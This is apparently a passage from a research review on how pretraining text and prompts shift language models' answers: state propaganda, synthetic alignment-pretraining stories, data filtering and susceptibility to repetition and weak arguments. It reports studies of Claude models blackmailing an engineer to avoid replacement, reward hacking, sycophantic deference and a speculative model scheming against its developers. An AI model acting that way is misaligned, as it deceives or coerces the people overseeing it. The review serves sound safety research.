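To find out whether state text could change a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on up to 64,000 documents of three kinds:

- articles that the government had scripted
- articles from state-controlled newspapers that the government had not scripted, matched to the first group by broad topic, year and length
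- general Chinese web pages, leaving out any that overlapped much with state text.

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. For each of 144 questions about Chinese politics, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with that of a model without the extra pretraining, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should have chosen each model's answer about half the time.

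After only 6,400 scripted articles, it preferred the new answer almost 80 per cent of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web pages both said yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democracy.

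The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a complete reversal. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and the scripted articles still had the largest effect.

This is the best evidence in the paper that state text can cause a change, but it doesn't show how large the change is in ChatGPT. The model saw the state articles at the end of its pretraining, and recent text tends to have more influence. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than updating the whole model. They got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so post-training in the same language can apparently undo some of the influence of pretraining.

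### The same question in Chinese and English

Llama's answers changed most in Chinese and in languages that share many of its characters, such as Japanese. The researchers therefore expected commercial models to give answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. They put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. On average, 75.3 per cent of the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable. For 191 questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent.

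They repeated the test with other models and a larger set of questions, using language models as judges.

| Company | Model | Chinese answer about China more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's more capable model had the larger difference. Two pairs of models aren't much evidence, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability led models to discount state text.

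The pattern also appeared with 822 questions that people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a separate sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, 46 people wanted it to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, while 29 wanted an answer to a question. So any slant may end up in text that people submit under their own names.

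If a model had weighed the state's reasons and accepted them, it should give much the same answer in either language. The difference suggests that it has learned what people tend to say in each language. Slocum's planted claims did carry over from English into other languages, but none of the documents about them contradicted them, whereas a commercial model's training data presumably includes plenty of criticism of the Chinese government in English.

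Propaganda may explain only part of the difference. Training on general Chinese web pages made Llama's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, even though the researchers excluded pages that overlapped with state text. Chinese writers may sincerely think better of that government than English-speaking writers do, or censors may have deleted criticism of it. A search for copied phrases can't measure the influence of articles that censors removed or that people were afraid to write.

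### Thirty-seven countries

For a broader test, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English.

In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while OpenAI's models tended to be less favourable to the government in the national language.

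To check whether models give more flattering answers about everything in these languages, the researchers also used the languages to ask about the United States and China. They mostly didn't find the same pattern. But the result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers also didn't examine what text the models had been trained on in each language.

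The account in Good Authority emphasizes missing criticism. If a government forbids critical reporting, a model has less of it to learn from and could give a flattering picture of the government even if every article in its training data was accurate. The researchers also ran a small study of national vaccine schedules, which suggested that health authorities influence models in a similar way. So the influence doesn't seem to depend on the text being propaganda.

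State media can make up far more of the available text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that they accounted for up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. So a government can dominate coverage of a subject in one language even if there is plenty of independent reporting about it in another.

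### Newer models

The audits of Chinese and English answers date from November 2023 to September 2024. The memorisation tests and the 37-country study date from early 2025. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on current models.

One researcher gave newer models the first halves of 2,000 phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. The models completed many more phrases than older models had, and they still completed the state media phrases at least as often as the others. Their recall of ordinary phrases had improved too, so this doesn't suggest that newer models are especially prone to repeating state text.

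Every current model that Messing tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the margin by which answers were more favourable in the national language tended to be larger where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation measures how consistent this pattern is, not how strongly the answers favour the government.

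These results are some evidence against the argument from comprehension. Current models can probably recognise a party slogan and explain who uses it, but their answers still vary with the language of the question. However, the models weren't asked to evaluate the state's claims first, which might have changed their answers.

### Propaganda or company policy?

Models from Chinese companies are harder to interpret. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and rated DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99 per cent of prompts. Messing compared nine current models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Even in English, it used party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

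DeepSeek may have absorbed these phrases from its training data, but *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The paper distinguishes such censorship from biases that a model inherits from its training data.

A refusal to answer is a fairly clear sign of company policy, because a model is unlikely to learn to refuse from newspaper articles. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusing to reframing in Chinese models that can process images. A model that reframes a question in the government's terms looks much more like one that has learned from the government's text.

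*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that outsiders have difficulty separating the effects of a model's training data, supported languages and moderation policies. The company's region affects all three. For instance, YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text may influence it more than it influences Claude, which supports more languages.

Comparing one American model's answers in two languages avoids some of this difficulty, because the company and the model stay the same. OpenAI has no obvious reason to make ChatGPT more favorable to the Communist Party only when people write in Chinese. Its policies could still contribute to the difference by accident. If most of its post-training is in English, that training may affect the English answers more and leave more of the corpus's influence in the Chinese ones.

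Company policy could also hide whether a model has absorbed propaganda. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea. A model might learn a different answer from each, but its replies might not show the difference if the company trained it to describe both positions neutrally.

### How much of this applies to crude propaganda?

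State news is often professionally written, so this research is weaker evidence about low-quality text than its results might suggest. *MediaGPT* (2023) presents a model for Chinese media trained on about 250 gigabytes of published articles, including some from outlets with official backgrounds. The paper describes this material as high in quality and credibility. The scripted articles' main weaknesses are their source and their signs of mass production. These studies didn't measure how persuasive Chinese readers find the articles, so we can't conclude that models accepted text that people reject.

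Newspaper articles scripted by the government affected Llama more than other newspaper articles did. A person who saw the same sentences in thirty newspapers on one day would have good reason to suspect a common author, but the repetition doesn't seem to have weakened the scripted articles' effect on Llama. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes ideas easier for a model to pick up. But they matched the articles only by broad topic, so the scripted ones may have had more effect simply because they praised the government more.

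The researchers expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mostly in one country. The Pravda network meets the first two conditions, but it publishes in dozens of languages, and in English or French its articles compete with a vast amount of other reporting. If the researchers are right, the network should have more influence in smaller languages and on subjects that few other people write about, such as an accusation against Varnholm's council.

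### What developers remove before training

Developers usually discard much of the text their crawlers collect. If a model never repeats a claim from a Pravda site, that may be because a filter removed the article before training, not because the model discounted the claim.

Quality filters often apply simple rules, such as a limit on repeated lines, or use a classifier to select text that resembles a trusted sample. These methods mostly measure how a page is written, so they should catch some badly translated propaganda but would probably let a well-edited state newspaper through.

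A developer could instead have a capable model read each page before training and remove whatever it recognises as propaganda. Slocum's Llama model could often recognise documents as synthetic but still learned from them, whereas a filter would use that ability to keep such text out of the training data.

Deduplication removes repeated pages, so it should work well against a network that posts the same article on hundreds of sites, but less well against copied passages. CulturaX was already deduplicated, and it still contained the 3.1 million documents that matched state text. Most of these shared only some passages with a state article. If two pages have 500 sequences each and share 100, they contain 900 different sequences between them, and the shared ones make up only 11 per cent. A filter that removes pages with at least 80 per cent in common would keep both.

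Developers can also block particular websites, but blocking all the known government and news sites would have removed only about 12 per cent of the documents that matched Chinese state text. The researchers may have missed some official sites, so a more complete list might remove somewhat more.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model intended to represent different languages more equally, whose developers tried to filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They were concerned about ordinary Russian websites as well as the Pravda network. They argue that because Russian law suppresses other opinions on some topics, Russian-language pages on those topics disproportionately express the state's view, so their agreement doesn't reflect a real consensus. They therefore filtered the Russian-language data by topic. As far as they know, nobody had filtered training data for state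 propaganda in this way before.

This reason for removing text has little to do with its quality. Even if every article were fluent, calm and accurate, the collection could still mislead a model because people who disagreed were not free to publish. A model would have difficulty detecting this from the articles alone, but a developer who knows about the law can allow for it.

Filtering by topic has drawbacks too. Unless the developers make exceptions, it may remove the work of independent journalists who write in Russian. It also leaves fewer pages on the subject, so any propaganda that gets through makes up a larger share of what remains. If a filter removed 880 of the 900 pages accusing Varnholm's council and all of the 100 careful ones, the accusation would be the only account left in the corpus, though 20 pages might be too few for the model to learn it.

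## Can formulaic stories about AI change how a model behaves?

Several groups have trained models on machine-written stories and articles in which AI behaves well. Much of this text is repetitive and obviously mass-produced, and few people would read it for pleasure. The researchers mainly wanted to change how models behave, such as whether they deceive the people they work for, rather than what they believe about the world.

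### Five thousand novels

Aaron Silverbook finished the novels that Alexander's grant had supported and described his method in *Silicon Morality Plays*. Each novel retells an existing plot with a helpful AI added. In his *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a supportive AI companion who doesn't turn evil in the third act. Silverbook reused old plots because models that invent their own tend to lose track of the story and continue past where it should end. He gave the models a plot outline, three random plot devices from the website TV Tropes, and several pages of writing advice. He thought that with this much help, some of them could write text that was "nearly enjoyable to read".

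Silverbook's next project used stories about an invented angelic being instead of an AI. TurnTrout had proposed training a model on such stories and then telling the model that it was one of these beings, so that it wouldn't draw on what it had read about evil machines. In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook reported that his team had generated 40,000 of these stories, each about 10,000 words long. The stories were set in periods from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and each illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have.

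Silverbook had not expected this to work, and he described the first results as "mildly positive". He suspected that the stories, though too repetitive for people to enjoy, were not repetitive enough to be ideal for training. Blunter text, which repeated that the beings were always good and that the model was one of them, seemed to work slightly better. He became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give a model a character, and suggested trying something closer to CoComelon, a series of very simple videos for small children. He also worried that misleading models about whether they were benevolent angels would confuse them.

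### Pretraining on documents about good AI

Silverbook's partners at Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, ran the experiments. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a final stage known as midtraining. The four main models differed only in what they read about AI:

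- One read the ordinary corpus, including whatever it contained about AI.
- One read a filtered corpus. A list of keywords had flagged about 9 per cent of the text, and the researchers replaced it with other pages.
- One read the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI behaving badly, which made up about 1 per cent of its tokens.
- One read the ordinary corpus plus the same proportion of documents about AI behaving well.

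The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was aligned (what the AI's developers would want), and the other was misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI itself.

For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated thousands of news reports, research papers, science fiction passages and other documents about AIs in similar situations. The documents described what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

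| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. They worked about as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular questions. But guessing would produce about 50 per cent misaligned choices, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for aligned ones. A small model with such weak preferences may be easier to influence than one with a settled character.

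All four models then went through the same post-training. For the results in the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained on text about aligned AI kept its advantage, making misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

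Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the documents about misaligned AI only near the end of training, misaligned choices rose to 67 or 74 per cent, depending on the stage, and stayed above 40 per cent after post-training. A model trained on documents about aligned AI only in its last billion tokens finished with 9 per cent misaligned choices, the same as the model trained on about ten times as many of these documents.

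Ordinary training can apparently achieve a similar result. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size that was never trained on these documents, made misaligned choices 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt. Tice and colleagues also say that their post-training targeted different risks from the ones they tested and left out several methods now common at large companies.

The study measured behaviour only in a narrow sense, because the models picked an action from a list and had no chance to carry it out. It also didn't vary the literary quality of the documents, so it doesn't show whether clumsier ones would have worked as well.

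### Why the fiction did worse

Tice and colleagues also tested Silverbook's retold novels and his angel stories, and both did much worse than the documents from the main experiment. The angel stories seemed to help when the prompt told the model that it was one of the beings in them, but only compared with the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers had added the stories to a filtered corpus, and filtering alone reduces misaligned choices, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

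Silverbook took the results to mean that blunt repetition works better than stories, but the experiment can't show this. The documents in the main experiment were about AI systems instead of angels, and they described the same kinds of dilemma as the test questions, while many of the stories were about low-stakes situations. Most of a novel is also plot, scenery and other characters, so a model learns less about AI behaviour per token. The researchers suggest both explanations, and add that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a story about Huck Finn to a decision about its own successor.

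### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of Tice's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

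On Tice's questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversation tests, including real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception, the copies that had read about aligned and misaligned AI usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. The copy that had read about misaligned AI behaved better on one test, and the copy that had read about aligned AI behaved better on a blackmail test. On tasks that required tools, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

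If the model had simply imitated the AIs it read about, the two sets of documents should have pushed it in opposite directions. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets made alignment failures more salient, which may have helped the model learn good behaviour from its later training. If so, the subject of the documents matters more than their moral. The researchers call these results preliminary and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few for the intended effect.

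### Stories and reasons

Anthropic reported better results with its own stories. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this with stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though they were clearly fictional and didn't target the situations in the tests.

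A later set of about 12,000 stories narrated the thoughts of characters as they set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the researchers' other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of positive stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers don't know whether the characters' psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

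The team also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations. The table shows how often it then misbehaved, on average, in three tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusing temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing them with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
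| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | Not given | 19% |

The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is good evidence that reasons help, although the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. In both sets, the assistant faced similar temptations and always refused them. For the second set, the researchers gave the model extra instructions as it wrote, such as to oppose deception and acknowledge uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The replies contained more ethical reasoning as a result, but they may also have become more honest or more deferential.

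In the advice data, giving reasons doesn't seem to have been enough. Claude drafted each reply with instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Training on the first drafts barely reduced misbehaviour, although they presumably contained reasons too. The quality of the replies made a large difference, whereas citing authorities in Slocum's experiments did not. Quality here meant how closely a reply followed the constitution, not how well it was written.

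The post's experiments don't fairly compare stories with reasoning. The researchers trained the model on the stories before it had learned to be an assistant, but trained a finished Claude model on the advice data. The stories also contained reasons, since the narrator explained why characters acted as they did. So the results support the idea that models learn more from explained behaviour than from behaviour alone, but they don't show that models learn more from argument than from fiction.

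These results also don't show that the reasons persuaded the model. Training on replies full of ethical reasoning teaches a model to write such reasoning, and once it has written that blackmail is wrong, it is less likely to choose it. In one reply after training on the advice data, the model went through five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of ethical principles. Researchers could test for persuasion by replacing the good reasons with bad ones that support the same action, while keeping the length and tone the same, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

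Anthropic's policy of explaining itself to Claude relies on a similar idea about how training generalises. *Claude's Constitution* gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the user. Claude might conclude from such a rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

### When a model's words and behaviour differ

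Documents can also affect what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the character that developers wanted the models to have. Two models given identical further training could then end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that documents could also fail to have the intended effect. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program exit before any tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated ways. Telling the model in its training prompts that the hacks are acceptable can prevent this, so Jose and Stastny tried putting the same message into 56,000 synthetic documents.

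At first the documents seemed to work. Llama 3.3 70B gave favourable answers about reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't been trained on the documents. The instruction in the prompt did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking to specific ethical views, and the models adopted those views after they learned to hack. Jose and Stastny concluded that documents can create a new association fairly predictably but do not easily override an old one. This fits the difficulty Slocum and colleagues had planting egregious falsehoods. It also means a model can repeat what the documents taught it and still behave differently after further training.

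### Would a capable model see through this text?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that the method may work on today's models but fail on more capable ones. Synthetic articles describe events that no other text in the corpus mentions, and models are very good at working out where a text came from. A capable enough model might realise that its developers had fabricated a large amount of text to change its picture of the world and had filtered out other text. The essay compares this to the familiar story of a child who rebels after discovering that its parents lied to keep it safe. A model that identified with the child might distrust its developers and scheme against them.

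The essay's author calls the idea speculative. A model could plausibly recognise such text, since current models can usually identify machine-written prose and Slocum's Llama could tell that its training documents were synthetic. But one commenter pointed out that there is no evidence that recognition would lead to resentment. The commenter thought a model without good early examples would be more likely to resent its later safety training.

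Commenters also argued that developers could avoid deceiving the model by labelling the documents as synthetic stories meant to give it a good start. The essay's author supported this. Slocum's results suggest that such labels needn't stop the documents from working, since warnings that a text was false had little effect on plausible claims. Anthropic has already been fairly open about its use of synthetic training data. *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution to produce many kinds of it. The worry about deception also seems weaker for novels, because readers of obvious fiction aren't expected to believe that its events happened.

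Another reply was that during pretraining, a model has no settled personality and probably can't reflect on why it is reading a particular page. By the time it can, the documents will already have given it better habits for the next stage of training. To resent them later, it would have to recall them in detail and distinguish them from the other synthetic text that developers use. The author replied that once a model's personality emerged, it might use what it learned in pretraining to reason about how its developers made it. The author thought synthetic mathematics problems wouldn't bother it, because they don't misrepresent the world.

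The author also doubted that Slocum's results could settle the question. Tice's team had generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, hundreds of times more than Slocum and colleagues used for a claim, and larger models might come to store fabricated text differently from genuine text. No experiment has tested this directly. OpenAI's researchers raised the more immediate possibility that such documents make a model better at noticing when it is being tested, which would improve its scores even if it behaved no better elsewhere.

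### Does AI fiction cause misbehaviour at all?

When Anthropic published its work on blackmail, it posted on social media that the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* disputes this claim. The essay uses "hyperstition" to mean the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.

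Anthropic had some evidence that pretraining was involved. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falling back on what it had learned about AI characters. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter version of the post for general readers, reports that scaled-down training based on the company's usual post-training only slightly reduced a smaller model's misbehaviour. This suggests that the usual training failed to correct the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model had read to acquire it.

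The critic offered two other explanations. The model may have learned from stories about human blackmailers and played the part of an employee about to lose his job. The scenario encouraged this by including a threat of replacement and compromising information about the engineer, which would serve no purpose in a story unless somebody used them. Or the model's later training may have given it a weak drive to seek power. Stories about good AI could have suppressed the behaviour in either case, so their success doesn't show what caused it. The result with other names doesn't show the cause either, because a model that stops acting like Claude could imitate a human blackmailer as easily as a fictional robot.

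The scenario was contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. A test designed this way may reveal more about how a model continues a thriller than about how it would act in real use.

Some commenters defended Anthropic. One argued that the cause of a problem and the best remedy can differ, so the success of ethical reasoning doesn't rule out fiction as the source. The critic agreed that models learn characters in pretraining, and favoured leaving stories about psychotic AI out of the corpus. But the critic argued that a superhuman AI wouldn't need fiction to learn that power is useful for almost any goal. The critic also objected that blaming fiction puts pressure on people who write about the dangers of AI, when the companies choose what to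 train on.

The most direct evidence comes from Tice's filtered model, in which removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent. One of Tice's colleagues called this improvement modest and said it was unclear whether self-fulfilling misalignment was the most important risk. The filter also removed news and safety research along with the fiction, so the experiment can't show which removal caused the reduction. A better test would remove stories about evil AI from one corpus and stories about human blackmailers from another, then run a model trained on each through the blackmail scenario.

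## What does a model do with a weak argument in its prompt?

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a crude article that accuses Varnholm's council of poisoning the water, then asks who poisoned it. If the model names the council, it may have been persuaded, meaning that it judged the article's argument to be good. It may instead have deferred to the user, who seems to believe the article. Researchers call this sycophancy. Or it may have taken the question as an instruction to answer from the article, as a student answers questions about a passage on a reading test without believing it.

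One answer can't show which of these happened, but researchers can change one part of the prompt at a time.

| Change to the prompt | The model should name the council less often if it had |
|---|---|
| Replace the article's evidence with an insult | found the argument good |
| Remove any sign that the user believes the article | deferred to the user |
| Ask what really happened, not what the article says | followed an instruction |

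Most experiments change only one of these, and some leave an instruction in place that makes the results hard to interpret.

### When two documents disagree

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers gave the models two passages from real websites with each question, one for each answer. They paired each passage with different passages for the other answer and counted how often the model's answer agreed with it. Then they had another model edit the passages and counted again.

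Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral didn't make a passage more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. Adding a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the user's question helped much more. Models' own ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with which passages swayed their answers.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models from 2023. The researchers told the models to use only the supplied text. A model that followed this instruction had to side with one of the passages even if neither was persuasive to it, so the experiment measured which text a model relied on, not whether the text changed its view. The passages also came without web addresses, so the models often couldn't identify who had published them.

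Newer models do respond to sources when the prompt names them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. The researchers showed each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or company, such as a person's nationality. The details were equally plausible and the format was the same, so the models couldn't choose by prior knowledge or prose style. The researchers then added an invented source to each table and measured how much the probability of an answer changed. If a model gave an answer a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 65 per cent with them, its preference was 15 points.

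Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media accounts. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's academic title made little difference. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still usually picked a side, although nothing in the tables showed which side was right.

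A model may also favour evidence because it is recent. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about how reliable the evidence was. This would help propagandists, because putting today's date on a page is much easier than building a good reputation.

### Repetition in the prompt

Schuster and colleagues then gave the claim from social media more support than the government's claim, using three methods that separate the number of sources from the number of copies.

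| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when the prompt contained two copies of its table, even when both copies came from the same account. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two accounts, the models still preferred the government's claim. A rational reader would do the reverse. These models would presumably count fifty copies of an accusation against Varnholm's council as fifty sources.

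Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in people. Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer with and without the repetition, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When a repeated claim with no source competed with a claim from a government, this combination reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept most of its preference for the government source.

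The models had to answer without reasoning first, which probably increased the effect of repetition. A model that could write out its reasoning might detect that two tables were identical and came from the same account. The models also had no prior information about the invented people, so repeating a claim might have less effect when it contradicts what a model learned in training.

### Fallacies and false authority

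*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether bad arguments can change answers that models otherwise get right. The researchers built 19,492 arguments for false answers to 1,952 factual questions, with each argument based on one of ten fallacies. One argument claimed that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide (the right answer is oxygen).

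The researchers first asked the question and continued only if the model answered correctly. They then stated the false claim without an argument and dropped the case if the model accepted it. Finally, they presented up to three fallacious arguments and repeated the question after each one. A model counted as resisting if it never switched to the wrong answer.

The three sizes of Llama 3.1 resisted weak arguments in 60, 70 and 77 per cent of cases, and the largest resisted most often. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, resisted in 89 per cent, and GPT-4 in 71 to 91 per cent, depending on the set of questions. The largest Llama resisted only 29 per cent of arguments based on equivocation, which uses a word in two senses. GPT-4 resisted only 39 per cent of false appeals to authority on one set of questions, but at least 71 per cent on the others.

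So capable models can give up a correct answer after reading a bad argument, even when they have just rejected the bare claim. This looks more like persuasion than Wan's results do. But the arguments could include forged facts as well as fallacies, and a model that accepted the forged facts might have drawn a reasonable conclusion from them. The researchers also didn't test sound arguments, so they can't show whether the fallacies worked better or worse than good reasons would have.

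An older paper, *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), found that fallacious arguments were 41 per cent more likely than logical ones to convince GPT-3.5, and 69 per cent more likely to convince GPT-4. These are relative increases. Shen and colleagues also point out that the debates were about matters of opinion, such as whether the school day should be longer. A model that changes its mind on such a question hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

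*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested models and people with the same arguments, which is necessary to find out whether bad arguments that fail on people work on models. The difference between models and people depended on how an argument was written and which persuasion strategy it used, but not on the type of claim. All the models were harder to persuade when they observed the exchange as a third party than when they played the person being persuaded.

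False authority seems to affect models in a less straightforward way. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Both kinds of citation made the models hallucinate more. Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate most when they accompanied true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. If models simply believed whatever had a citation, we would expect fabricated citations to do most harm beside false claims. The prestige of the cited journal or conference hardly mattered, which fits Slocum's finding that citing famous institutions made no difference in training.

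A model may be more deferential when it lacks knowledge. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added unjustified statements of authority to wrong answers and had reasoning models judge the answers. The models' accuracy stayed fairly stable when they judged which answers people would prefer, but they were more susceptible on factual questions. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 gave up a correct judgement after reading misinformation with a citation. The researchers think the models defer when they lack confidence, as a model asked about Varnholm's water probably would.

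### The same argument from a user

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) separated the effect of an argument's quality from deference to the person making it. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each model with a different answer that another model had given. Whenever a model's first answer was wrong, the challenger's was right, so switching was sometimes correct.

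In one condition, a user challenged the model's answer in a follow-up message. In another, the model saw its answer and the challenger's side by side and judged which was more accurate. The researchers also varied how much of the challenger's reasoning the user gave and how casually the user spoke. The table gives averages across the eight models.

| Form of the challenge | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
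|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison, full reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| User gives the full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| User gives half the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| User asks the model to assess a bare answer | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure?", with the other answer | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be", with the other answer | 76% | 93% |

Deference probably explains why models gave up more right answers when a user presented the arguments. The quality of the arguments can't explain it, because the first two rows contain the same ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80 per cent of its right answers to users but only 43 per cent in the comparison. The difference was smaller for GPT-4.1 (24 and 13 per cent), while GPT-4o mini switched more often in the comparison.

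The reasons still had some effect. Models switched more often when they saw more of the reasoning, and not only because the text was longer. In a sample of 319 cases with full reasoning, another model scored both arguments out of 25. On average, the challenger's argument scored 0.89 points higher than the challenged model's own when that model had switched, and 2.58 points lower when it hadn't.

The last row is harder to interpret. A user who says "The answer should be C" gives no reasons, yet this was the most effective challenge. The model may have been deferring to a confident user, or it may have taken the sentence as an instruction to answer C, or as a report of the official answer. A useful test would have a stranger make the same confident assertion, and separately have the user ask for C while saying that it is wrong. This would be better than asking the model for its own view in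 a new conversation without the user's remark, where it could stop answering C whether it had been deferring or obeying.

A user's opinion can also be evidence, since users sometimes know things that a model doesn't. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compared each model's change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule would justify, and still found sycophancy in several models. So when a user says that a Pravda article is convincing, a model might reasonably believe the article a little more, but these results suggest that the increase would often be too large.

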